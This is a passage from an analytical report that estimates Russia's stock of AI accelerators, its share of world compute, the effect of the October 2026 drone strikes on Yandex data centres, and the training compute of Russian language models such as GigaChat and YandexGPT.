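| A new copy of Chervonenkis | 2025 or later | 502 | 1,000 | no |

The minimums in the table are for 16-bit performance, but Epoch AI uses each chip's fastest format among 32, 16 and 8 bits, so Grom could qualify. The only Russian machines that clearly belong in the dataset are the five Yandex and Sber machines, which total about 1,590 H100-equivalents. Sber's 9,000 GPUs and the Dell servers from India can't be added as clusters because their locations and the number at each site aren't public. Even 900 H100s bought for one site in 2025 would have been too few to meet the minimum.

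These rules explain why Russia is missing from the paper's chart of country shares, which shows only countries that held more than 3% of the total at some point. In March 2025 the United States had 850,000 H100-equivalents in the dataset, about three-quarters of the total, so 3% was around 34,000. The five Russian machines together had less than a twentieth of that. Russia was most likely to have passed 3% at the end of 2021, but it would have done so only if the whole dataset then contained less than about 53,000 H100-equivalents.

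Pilz and colleagues estimated the dataset's coverage by comparing it with figures for chip production and sales. It held about 10% of the performance of all AI chips ever produced and about 15% of what the largest companies owned, so they put overall coverage at 10–20%. They infer that each country's true capacity is probably five to ten times what the dataset contains. For Russia, this would give 8,000 to 16,000 H100-equivalents.

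The method doesn't suit Russia, although the range it produces looks reasonable. The multiplier describes the gap in 2025 for countries whose companies were still announcing new machines, whereas the five Russian machines all date from 2021 or earlier. The estimate would be the same if no Indian servers had ever arrived. Coverage also varies by owner. Epoch AI puts it at 43% for Meta and 0% for Apple, and no one knows the figure for Yandex or Sber.

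Epoch AI has since marked the dataset as deprecated and refers readers to its database of large AI data centres, which draws on satellite images. The older dataset is still useful as a record of Russia's machines from 2019 to 2021, but it is unlikely to include newer ones.

### Recent figures for Russia

The industry's figure of about 10,000 GPUs in Russian data centres in early 2025 is the closest thing to a recent national total, but it looks too low.

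Customs data might eventually yield a better figure. In October 2026 Epoch AI introduced a tool that estimates each country's share of the world's AI chips from customs records and domestic production. Since 2022, 72% of the compute has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and the remaining 18% to all other countries, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Any Russian figure from such a method would need careful handling, because KSE Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group that tracks Russia's imports of sensitive goods, has had no comprehensive Russian customs data after 2023 and relies on mirror statistics.

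### Removing the overlap

Russia doesn't make AI accelerators, so every chip a Russian company has installed since 2022 was either imported in that time or already in the country. Purchase and import counts therefore cover the same chips, and a purchase adds to the total only if the import count missed it.

The largest possible overlap is between Sber's reported 9,000 GPUs and the 1,111 Dell servers, which probably held 8,888 H100s. If two-thirds of Sber's chips are A100s and one-third are H100s, as guessed earlier, the bank has 6,000 A100s and 3,000 H100s, or about 4,900 H100-equivalents. The Dell servers can't have supplied the A100s, but they could easily have supplied the H100s, since they were by far the largest known batch to reach Russia before the 9,000 figure appeared in February 2025.

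- Simple addition gives 8,900 + 4,900 = 13,800 H100-equivalents.
- If all of Sber's H100s came in the Dell servers, subtracting 3,000 leaves 10,800.
- If the 9,000 also includes the roughly 1,900 chips in the two Christofari machines, the other 7,100 could all have come in the Dell servers. Sber would then add nothing, and the total would be 8,900.

The last possibility would mean that Sber bought almost no accelerators in 2022 and 2023, just as it was starting to build large language models. That is unlikely, but it is a suitable assumption for a low estimate.

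### Low, central and high totals

The table gives the stock in H100-equivalents. It doesn't subtract chips that have failed or that the drone strikes of October 2026 destroyed.

| Component | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven TOP500 machines of 2021 | 1,650 | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| Other accelerators from before 2022 | 0 | 800 | 3,300 |
| Moscow State University's MSU-270 and HSE University | 130 | 230 | 440 |
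| Dell servers from India, 2024 | 8,000 | 8,900 | 8,900 |
| Sber's chips from other suppliers | 0 | 1,900 | 4,900 |
| Other Western chips imported since 2022 | 0 | 2,900 | 15,800 |
| Chinese accelerators | 0 | 0 | 3,800 |
| **Total, rounded** | **9,800** | **16,400** | **38,800** |

The low total includes only chips for which there is specific evidence. It counts the 998 Dell servers whose specifications listed H100s and excludes the other 113. It also uses the lowest estimate for MSU-270 and assumes that all of Sber's purchases are already counted in other rows.

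For accelerators that companies owned before 2022 but never put on the TOP500, the central figure is half the capacity of the listed machines and the high figure is twice the capacity of the listed machines. Both figures are guesses. Yandex and Sber probably had some unlisted hardware in their clouds, but a large hidden stockpile from before the war is unlikely.

The central figure for Sber adds only its 6,000 A100s, on the assumption that its H100s came in the Dell servers. The high figure adds the H100s too, on the assumption that none of Sber's chips came in those servers. It keeps the same mix of chips rather than counting 9,000 H100s, because getting that many from other suppliers would mean that Sber alone had found a second channel as large as the Indian one.

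The row for other Western chips covers any that Yandex, MTS, smaller clouds, banks and state bodies may have imported outside the Indian shipments. The estimate starts from Kodik's rough count of "thousands" of GPU servers imported in 2024.

| | Central | High |
|---|---|---|
| Other GPU servers imported, 2022–2026 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Share with eight data-centre accelerators | one-third | one-half |
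| Accelerators | 5,300 | 24,000 |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| H100-equivalents | 2,900 | 15,800 |

The central case takes "thousands" to mean 2,500 servers in 2024, about 1,400 of which didn't come from Shreya, the Indian exporter of the Dell servers, and adds 600 for all the other years. The high case assumes 5,000 servers in 2024 and about 2,100 for the other years. The central share of one-third is roughly the share of GPU server orders that Gigant attributed to AI. For the value per chip, the central case assumes Sber's mix of A100s and H100s, and the high case assumes equal numbers of each.

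There is no good evidence of a large delivery of Chinese accelerators, so the central total includes none. The high total allows for 7,500 chips, which is 1% of Huawei's planned output of the Ascend 950PR in 2026, with each counted as half an H100.

The central estimate is about 29,000 physical accelerators, nearly three times the industry's figure. Growth after early 2025 can explain only a small part of the gap, because most of those chips would already have been in Russia by then.

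### Which assumption matters most

Changing one row at a time, while the others stay at their central values, shows how much each contributes to the uncertainty.

| Row changed | Total with its low value | Total with its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Other Western chips imported since 2022 | 13,500 | 29,300 |
| Sber's chips from other suppliers | 14,500 | 19,400 |
| Chinese accelerators | 16,400 | 20,200 |
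| Other accelerators from before 2022 | 15,600 | 18,900 |
| Dell servers from India | 15,500 | 16,400 |
| University machines | 16,300 | 16,600 |

Imports by companies other than Sber are by far the largest source of uncertainty in the national total, accounting for more than half of the gap between the central and high estimates. The number of servers is the least reliable input to the import estimate. A reliable count of the GPU servers that entered Russia in 2023 and 2024 would therefore improve the total more than perfect information about MSU-270 or the TOP500 machines.

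The Dell row has a narrow range only because the table assumes that the traders who imported the servers sold them in Russia. If none of the servers had stayed there, the central total would lose 8,900, but Sber's 3,000 H100s would have to be counted under another source, so the total would fall to about 10,500. The low total would fall to 1,800, so it is a cautious estimate, but the true number could be lower. Large resales abroad seem unlikely, though, because Russian buyers were short of these chips and paid more for them than buyers elsewhere.

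Smuggling into China gives a rough check on the high end. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and press investigations, which pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimated a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 2.2 times the documented amount, and the top of the range is 5.3 times. If the same ratios held for the 8,900 H100-equivalents in the Dell servers, Russia's imports since 2022 would be about 20,000, or 47,000 at the high end. Adding the older chips would raise these totals to 22,000 and 52,000.

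These ratios are probably too large for Russia. Smugglers to China had to hide what they were doing from the start, whereas the Indian exporter broke no local law and declared its servers openly, so investigators could find an unusually large share of the trade in ordinary customs data. Still, the true total could plausibly be somewhat above 39,000.

### Russia's share of the world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, gives a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later estimated that makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were in operation, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. One quarter's sales explain most of the difference between 15 and 20 million. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, which was 65.5% of the leading makers'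 total, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. That puts the total for the quarter at about 4.5 million.

The total has grown a lot since then. The computing power sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, as You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found. That is a rise of about 26% per quarter, which gives the following sales for 2026:

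- First quarter: 4.5 × 1.26 ≈ 5.7 million
- Second quarter: 5.7 × 1.26 ≈ 7.1 million
- Third quarter: 7.1 × 1.26 ≈ 9.0 million

Together with the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, these bring the world total to about 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity over a year. Multiplying the roughly 15.5 million that makers had sold by September 2025 by that rate would give about 40 million, so the projection is at least consistent with Epoch AI's own figures.

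| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's stock, H100-equivalents | 9,800 | 16,400 | 38,800 |
| Share of 42 million | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.09% |

On the central estimate, Russia has about 0.04% of the world's AI compute, or one part in 2,600. Its share was about 0.08% at the end of 2025 and has halved because the world total doubled while few new chips reached Russia. At the third quarter's rate of sales, about every four hours the world adds as much compute as Russia has in total. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China is 40 times the central estimate for Russia's stock.

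The Russian and world totals differ slightly in which chips they cover and how they convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips begins in 2022, so it leaves out the older chips that make up about 15% of Russia's central total. It also uses 8-bit performance to calculate H100-equivalents. An A100 still comes to 0.315 of an H100, but a V100, which has no matrix circuits for 8-bit numbers, can fall to half its usual value. Using this method for Russia would lower its total by only about 70 H100-equivalents. Both differences are small compared with the factor of four between the low and high estimates for Russia, and even the high estimate is less than a thousandth of the world's AI compute.

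## How much of the stock can be used for training

Developers could probably use about a quarter of Russia's AI accelerators for training in late 2026, or some 3,800 of an estimated 16,400 H100-equivalents. The estimate of usable chips ranges from about 1,000 to 7,600. A usable chip has to work, have power and be free for training, and no Russian owner publishes how many of its chips meet these conditions. A single training run would have access to far fewer chips, because the usable ones are spread over many owners and sites.

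### Failed chips

Some accelerators fail every year. Since Nvidia left Russia, owners there can't simply return a failed chip to the maker under warranty. They have to rely on the trader who sold it, buy another through parallel import, or take parts from a broken server to keep others running.

Large companies outside Russia keep spare accelerators. In October 2026, ServerNews reported that Meta had tens of thousands of idle Nvidia accelerators in one supercluster as replacements for chips that fail. Russia's entire stock is only about 29,000 physical accelerators.

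There are no published failure rates for Russian accelerators. The table shows how three assumed rates would reduce the central estimate of the stock if owners replaced no failed chips. It assumes the chips from before 2022 are five years old and the rest are two and a half.

| Chips failing per year (assumed) | Share of the stock still working |
|---|---|
| 2% | 94% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 74% |

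The losses are fairly small because most of the stock is recent. At 5% a year, the machines from 2021 would have lost more, nearly a quarter of their chips.

### Electricity and racks

Before the strikes, Russian customers wanted 150–200 megawatts more data-centre capacity than they could get, according to Kommersant. The newspaper reports that Yandex lost about 115 megawatts of capacity in the strikes, and describes a shortage of hardware, electricity and racks.

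AI accelerators account for little of this demand. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, all 29,000 would draw about 41 megawatts. The true figure is lower because many are A100s, which use less power. Russia's data centres have a total capacity of 1.8 gigawatts, so the country has enough electricity for its accelerators.

Getting enough power and cooling to one place is difficult. A server with eight H100s needs about 11 kilowatts, and a room built for ordinary servers may not supply that much to a whole rack. In the summer of 2026, Yandex began adding liquid cooling to its older halls, using extra racks with heat exchangers, to control the temperature of its most heavily loaded racks. There is no public figure for how many Russian accelerators are in storage or running below full speed for lack of a suitable site.

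### Chips busy with users

Chips that answer users' requests can't train a model at the same time. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) describes quickly growing demand for these chips. Token use by Cloud.ru's customers grew 18-fold in less than eight months. Cloud.ru didn't give the totals, so this growth can't be converted directly into a number of chips.

Yandex's business AI service needed about 40 H100s on average to handle its traffic in the last quarter of 2025, by the rough calculation given earlier. If a service of that size grew 18-fold without becoming more efficient, it would need about 720 H100s, which is more than the capacity of Chervonenkis.

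Much of this demand is for foreign models. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed only 54% of the tokens on its AI Studio platform. Alibaba's Qwen processed 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 7.5%. Russian companies can therefore keep their accelerators busy serving paying customers without training any models, and a cloud company that is short of chips may find this more profitable than training.

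Nobody publishes the share of Russian accelerators that serve users. Even Yandex's three supercomputers, the machines best known for training language models, also run the company's services. Chips that are idle at night don't help much with a large training run, because it needs the same chips for weeks and developers would have to stop it every morning.

### Many owners and many sites

The table divides the central estimate of the national stock by owner, again on the assumption that Sber's H100s came in the Dell servers from India.

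| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sber | 5,300 | 32% |
| Yandex's three listed machines | 1,190 | 7% |
| Unknown buyers of the other Dell servers | 5,900 | 36% |
| Various buyers of other chips imported since 2022 | 2,900 | 18% |
| Various owners of unlisted chips from before 2022 | 800 | 5% |
| Universities and MTS | 290 | 2% |

Yandex probably owns some of the chips in the rows without a named owner. Sber's share may also be split, because Meduza describes Cloud.ru as part of the bank's ecosystem only until 2022. If all of Sber's chips were in one cluster, that cluster would have more than ten times the capacity of Chervonenkis, but there is no evidence that it exists.

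Slow links between sites would hinder owners who wanted to pool their chips. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different text, then shares its corrections to the model before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the corrections take up 200 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Sending them over a 100 Gbit/s line takes 16 seconds, which adds up to more than 18 days of waiting over 100,000 steps, unless the developers overlap the transfers with computation or share corrections less often.

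Mixing chip generations also wastes capacity. On paper, 1,000 A100s and 1,000 H100s make 1,315 H100-equivalents. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the H100s have to wait for the A100s, and the group performs like 2,000 A100s, or about 630 H100-equivalents. Developers can give the faster chips more work, but this makes the run harder to set up.

### The strikes of October 2026

Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six large data centres within four days. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that drones also struck Sber that month.

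| Night | Site | Condition afterwards | Listed machines there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 October | Yandex, Sasovo (Ryazan region) | completely halted | Chervonenkis, Lyapunov |
| 8–9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | several modules knocked out | none known |
| 10–11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | completely offline | Galushkin |
| October | Sber facility | unclear | unknown |

The locations of Sber's accelerators aren't public, so we can't estimate how many chips the bank lost in the strike. The mass attacks on data centres took place in both October and November, according to a review by the Russian news agency FederalPress.

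Yandex had regularly practised shutting down one of its six data centres and moving the load to the others, according to BBC reporting cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. But this time two sites were fully shut and a third was partly down, and Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode. The company advised customers to arrange backup capacity with Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, so some of the load moved to its competitors' hardware.

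The facilities hit in October had about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times. That would be about 200 megawatts of the national 1.8 gigawatts, well above the 115 megawatts in Kommersant's report. The two figures may measure different things, since part of the Kaluga site kept running. The Moscow Times links the 11% to *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026), published on 12 October, so the figure may cover only the three Yandex sites. Neither figure gives the number of accelerators in the buildings.

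Repairs could take up to six months. RFE/RL's Russian service gives this as the time needed to deliver replacement equipment, in which case the full repair could take longer. Amazon's experience also suggests that it could take longer, even though Amazon, unlike Yandex, can buy whatever hardware it needs. Six months after Iran attacked its data centres in the Persian Gulf in the spring of 2026, Amazon was still trying to recover customers' data in two of its zones in the United Arab Emirates.

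### Did soot ruin the supercomputers?

Four computing specialists told T-invariant that Yandex's capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza published the interviews in English on 15 October as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The specialists reasoned from the way Yandex cools its servers, with fans that draw in outside air, filter it and blow it across the racks. During a fire, the same fans can carry soot to machines that the flames never reach.

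Soot is mostly carbon, which conducts electricity. The conducting lines on a server's circuit boards are so close together that soot particles can bridge them, cause short circuits and burn out the board. Smoke can also corrode the metal. Liquid cooling would offer better protection, but the specialists doubted that Yandex had finished installing it everywhere. According to T-invariant, cleaning could take months and replacing the Nvidia chips could take years.

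The Association of Digital Platforms, an industry group, had raised a similar concern on 9 October. It told Kommersant that firefighting might have damaged equipment at Sasovo and that Yandex was not ready to confirm that it could restore the hardware.

Yandex first commented on the supercomputers on 26 October, saying that all three were undamaged and that it had removed them from their old locations. It said they would continue to run its services and train its language models. Kommersant reported that they would start work soon, but CNews noted that Yandex gave no date.

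The company has better information, because its engineers have handled the machines, while the specialists reasoned from the buildings' design and stated their conclusion only as a probability. Soot does not reach every rack in a burning building, and good filters or a quick shutdown of the fans could have kept much of it out. But Yandex has a strong interest in reassuring investors and customers, and during a war it has little reason to confirm that an attack succeeded.

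Yandex probably wouldn't have set up 472 servers elsewhere if most of them were beyond repair. But the move doesn't show whether they were clean or needed months of repair, because Sasovo and Vladimir had stopped working and the company would have had to remove the servers either way. Servers described as "undamaged" could also fail later, since corrosion from smoke may take time to cause failures.

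Later evidence is mostly about equipment other than the accelerators. Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 97% данных клиентов Yandex Cloud* (2026) reports that by 10 November Yandex had restored more than 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and could not recover the other 2.8%. The permanent loss suggests that the strikes destroyed some storage hardware. The high recovery rate fits Yandex's account a little better, but it doesn't show that the accelerators survived, because cloud companies keep copies of data at several sites.

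By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that any of the three was running again. Electricity probably isn't the obstacle. With the same allowance for servers and cooling, the machines' A100s need about 3 megawatts, a small fraction of what Yandex lost. Digital development minister Maksut Shadayev said the company had moved key systems to reserve sites and that his ministry had helped it find more sites, according to ServerNews. Installing and testing hundreds of servers and their network could still take months, so a delay wouldn't prove that the specialists were right.

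Most of the chips probably survived but were not yet available for training in early December. Yandex's statement and T-invariant's article agree at least that the machines were not running in October.

### What the dispute changes

The table shows three possibilities for Yandex's listed machines, in H100-equivalents. "Working" assumes all three machines restarted on 1 December 2026. "Delayed" assumes they restart six months after the strikes, and "lost" assumes none of the chips can be saved.

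| | Working | Delayed | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex's listed capacity, early December 2026 | 1,190 | 0 | 0 |
| Yandex's listed capacity, May 2027 | 1,190 | 1,190 | 0 |
| Its average over the year from 8 October 2026 | 1,010 | 600 | 0 |
| All seven TOP500 machines of 2021, early December 2026 | 1,650 | 460 | 460 |
| Largest cluster among the seven, early December 2026 | 502 | 250 | 250 |

If the machines are delayed or lost, the largest cluster left among the seven is Sber's Christofari Neo, provided the strike on Sber didn't affect it. The damage could also be somewhere between the cases shown in the columns. For example, if soot ruined the two machines at Sasovo but spared Galushkin in Vladimir, Yandex would keep 343 H100-equivalents.

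Replacing all three machines would take about 149 servers with eight H100s each. If parallel import still brings in 20 to 90 GPU servers a year, Yandex would need 1.5 to 7.5 years to replace them, even if it bought every imported server. T-invariant's estimate that replacement would take years is therefore realistic for chips that can't be saved, unless Yandex finds another supplier. Prices may also rise, as Kommersant warned on 11 October.

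Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, reports that Yandex will put the three machines at different sites. This won't break up a larger cluster, since a Forbes source quoted by CNews described them as independent nodes that could stand in different places. Separating them makes them harder to destroy together, but Yandex gives up the chance to join Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, which were both at Sasovo, into a cluster of nearly 850 H100-equivalents.

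Yandex may have lost other accelerators that nobody has counted. Kaluga, its largest data centre, has none of the listed machines, so it could well contain chips Yandex bought after 2022. The statement of 26 October covered only the three supercomputers.

### A rough figure for usable stock

The usable stock can be estimated by multiplying the installed stock by three shares:

usable stock = installed stock × share that works × share with power and a site × share free for training

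| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock, H100-equivalents | 16,400 | 16,400 | 16,400 |
| Share that works | 74% | 86% | 94% |
| Share with power and a site | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Share free for training | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| **Usable stock, H100-equivalents** | **1,000** | **3,800** | **7,600** |

The first share comes from the assumed failure rates. The central case for the second share leaves out Yandex's three machines, which are 7% of the installed stock, and another 3% to account for other chips without a site. The high case assumes that Yandex's machines are running. The third share is a guess. It could be low because customers prefer to run existing models, or higher because Sber emphasizes developing its own.

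If Yandex's machines were running, the central figure would rise by only about 300 H100-equivalents, because the formula assumes that they mostly serve users. It would rise by about 1,000 if Yandex used them only for training. The share of chips free for training matters more, since reducing it from 30% to 10% would lower the central figure by about 2,500. Figures from Sber and the cloud companies on how they divide their chips would therefore improve the estimate more than proof of what happened at Sasovo.

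## What Russian training runs reveal

Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra, from November 2025, is the largest Russian training run with enough published detail to estimate its compute, at roughly 3.0–4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger of Sber's two TOP500 machines would have taken about a year or more to train it, so Sber must have bought or rented many more chips. But the run doesn't confirm that Sber has the reported 9,000 GPUs, because if they were all H100s, they could have finished it in about two weeks, and fewer could have done it over a longer period.

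### Two formulas for training compute

Training compute, the total FLOP spent on training one model, can be estimated from the model or from the hardware. The first formula needs only the model's size and the amount of text it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens, which grows with the length of the text, so it somewhat underestimates the compute needed to train on long documents.

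The second formula starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds × utilisation

If a developer publishes all the other inputs to both formulas, readers can calculate the utilisation, because the two results have to be equal. Most Russian developers publish only the model's size and sometimes the token count.

The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts. Some or all of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the Sber company SaluteDevices, describes a model with 64 experts to choose from and two more that process every token. It has 20 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for any one token. The rest take up memory but add almost no computation.

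GigaChat 3 Ultra has 702 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active. Estimating its training compute from total rather than active parameters would give a figure almost 20 times too high.

Mixture-of-experts models save slightly less training time in practice than the formula implies. The SaluteDevices team found that its model, which uses 3.3 billion parameters for each token, trained twice as fast as dense models such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which use all their parameters for every token. Based on the number of active parameters, it should have trained 2.4 times as fast.

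### The utilisation of YaLM 100B

Yandex's YaLM 100B, a dense model released in 2022, is the best Russian case for applying both formulas. It has 100 billion parameters, and Yandex trained it on 1.7 terabytes of English and Russian text for 65 days, using 800 A100s, according to its release page, *YaLM 100B*. Chervonenkis has about twice as many A100s.

The 1.7 terabytes of text can be converted into a rough number of tokens. SaluteDevices' tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, fit about 4.5 English or 4.2 Russian characters into each token. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Russian letter takes two, so a token is about 4.5 bytes of English or, allowing for spaces and punctuation, 7.5 bytes of Russian. The text would then be about 380 billion tokens if it were all English and 230 billion if it were all Russian, while a mixture might be 300 billion.

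- From the model: 6 × 100 billion × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP
- From the hardware at full peak: 800 × 312 trillion × 5.6 million seconds = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP
- Utilisation: 1.8 × 10^23 ÷ 1.4 × 10^24 ≈ 13%

The range of token counts gives a utilisation of 10–16%. Utilisation would be higher if Yandex's tokenizer produced more tokens from the same text, or if the model was trained on some of the text more than once. Training on all of it twice would double utilisation from about 13% to about 26%.

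The chips may have been busy for some of the other 87% of the time, repeating work lost in a crash or recalculating intermediate results to save memory. The formula doesn't count this repeated work. The chips may also have been waiting for data from one another, and the 65 days may include pauses.

### Sber's models

*GigaChat Family* describes training in more detail than most Russian sources, but its token counts are slightly inconsistent. It reports 9.5 trillion tokens for the main stage, while its listed data sources add up to 8.3 trillion and an appendix gives about 10 trillion for the complete process. The team used another 1.8 trillion to teach the model to handle longer texts. The total is therefore between 8.3 and 11.3 trillion tokens, or 1.6–2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

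The paper also mentions "8k pre-training steps", but training can't have taken only 8,000 steps. At 16.8 million tokens per step, that would process only 0.13 trillion tokens, and processing 9.5 trillion tokens would take about 570,000 steps. The "8k" probably refers to the length of the training texts, which was 8,192 tokens.

For hardware, the paper mentions only an environment with over 256 GPUs, but its figure for carbon emissions allows a rough check of utilisation. The team estimates that training the base model emitted 251 tonnes of CO2. At an assumed 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, that corresponds to about 630,000 kilowatt-hours. Doubling each chip's rated power to allow for servers and cooling, as in earlier calculations, gives the following:

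| If the chips were | Chip-hours | Days on 256 chips | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s | 780,000 | 128 | 19–25% |
| H100s | 450,000 | 73 | 10–14% |

The emissions figure could include failed attempts, in which case the final run was more efficient. Still, the result is close to the estimate for YaLM, and both are well below the 40% that planners often assume for a large run.

The same emissions data suggest that teaching the model to follow instructions, in the later stages of training, took little compute. The two instruction-following versions have totals of 253 and 255 tonnes, only 2–4 tonnes more than the base model. Leaving these stages out of an estimate therefore made little difference for this generation.

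GigaChat 3 Ultra was a far larger project. ai-sage's *GigaChat3* (2025), the model family's download page, dates the preview weights to November 2025. salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* describes the design as inspired by China's DeepSeek V3 but says Sber trained both models from scratch, without third-party weights. Borrowing a design saves engineers' time but doesn't reduce the FLOP needed for training, so all the compute used in the run counts as Sber's.

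The number of tokens is less certain. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, a software listing, puts the training corpus at 14 trillion tokens, while the cloud vendor's page immers.cloud's *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview* has more than 20 trillion. The higher figure may come from the smaller sister model, GigaChat 3 Lightning, whose description on Ollama gives 20 trillion. The two figures lead to these estimates:

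- 6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- 6 × 36 billion × 20 trillion = 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Lightning has only 1.8 billion active parameters, so its 20 trillion tokens took just 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Sber's next release, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, is the same size as the November model, and its model card describes improvements mainly to the later stages of training. The two models appear to share most of their basic training, so counting it twice would credit Sber with a second large run that probably never took place.

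GigaChat 3.5 Ultra did require a new training run, because its architecture is different. Sber launched it in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). It has 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active. Its model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, gives no token count. If Sber used 14–20 trillion tokens again, the run took 2.4–3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than its predecessor required.

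According to the card, Sber trained the model at every stage in an 8-bit floating-point format, which the H100 supports in hardware but the A100 does not. Sber therefore almost certainly used H100s, newer Nvidia chips, or another maker's equivalent. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 760–1,090 H100s could have finished the run in 90 days. Fewer might have been enough, because the H100's 8-bit peak is twice as high.

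Sber's developers had access to H100s by March 2026. When they submitted GigaChat 3.1 Ultra to a Russian benchmark, they listed 32 H100s as the hardware for the test, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026). They also listed a type of memory found in the server version of the chip, so they probably used four servers with eight chips each. The entry doesn't show where the servers were or which chips trained the model.

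### Yandex's models

Yandex said in 2023 that it had trained the first YandexGPT on its own supercomputers, but the training compute can't be calculated without the model's size and token count. More is known about YandexGPT 5 Lite, which has 8 billion parameters. According to systems-analysis.ru's *YandexGPT (language model)*, it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and then another 320 billion. That makes 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, four times the estimate for YaLM 100B. The total is higher because the model was trained on about 50 times as much text, although it has less than a tenth as many parameters.

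In November 2026 Yandex published *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a technical report on a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. Yandex trained it from scratch on 17.5 trillion tokens, which takes 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The actual total is higher because this figure excludes two training stages for longer texts and one for reasoning and tool use.

Besides the final run, Yandex tested changes to the data and design by training each version from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. Each test takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so nine would use more compute than the main stage of the final run.

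Yandex could easily have finished most of the training before October, so the model's release a month after the drone strikes doesn't show that the company's supercomputers survived. At 40% utilisation, Chervonenkis could have processed the 17.5 trillion tokens in about 18 days, and the whole project took around six months.

### Models that started from foreign weights

Some Russian developers take a foreign model whose parameters anyone can download and continue training it on Russian text. Only the added training counts towards Russian compute, because the original run used somebody else's chips.

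Yandex's previous large model, Alice AI LLM, came out in October 2025. Yandex built it by training Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B on "several trillion" more tokens. If that means 3–5 trillion, the added training took 4.0–6.6 × 10^23 FLOP with 22 billion active parameters. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, that comes to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 7 to 12 times what Yandex added.

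Crediting Yandex with the whole total would make Alice AI LLM the largest Russian training run, ahead of GigaChat 3 Ultra. It would also suggest that Yandex had far more chips than it needed for its part of the work.

The ratio is much more extreme for T-pro, a model from the Russian bank T-Bank. *T-pro-it-1.0* describes a first stage that trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on another 100 billion tokens. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens for the original training, 180 times as many. If T-Bank started from the version with 32 billion parameters, its first stage took only 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), the paper on the model's successor, describes an additional training stage of 40 billion tokens.

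Inherited compute still adds to a model's capability. Alice AI LLM benefits from Qwen3's training, regardless of who paid for the chips. As evidence of Russia's own chips, however, such a model shows only that its developer had enough compute for the last part of its training.

### The estimates side by side

The confidence rating in the table is high if the developer published both the active parameter count and the token count, medium if one of them is second-hand or derived, and low if the token count is assumed.

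| Model | Developer | Date | Active parameters, billion | Tokens, trillion | Training compute, 10^23 FLOP | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM 100B | Yandex | 2022 | 100 | 0.23–0.38 | 1.4–2.3 | medium |
| T-pro 1.0, first added stage | T-Bank | by June 2025 | 32 (assumed) | 0.1 | 0.2 | medium |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | Yandex | by June 2025 | 8 | 15.3 | 7.4 | medium |
| GigaChat-A3B-base | Sber | by June 2025 | 3.3 | 8.3–11.3 | 1.6–2.2 | high |
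| Alice AI LLM, added training | Yandex | October 2025 | 22 | 3–5 (assumed) | 4.0–6.6 | low |
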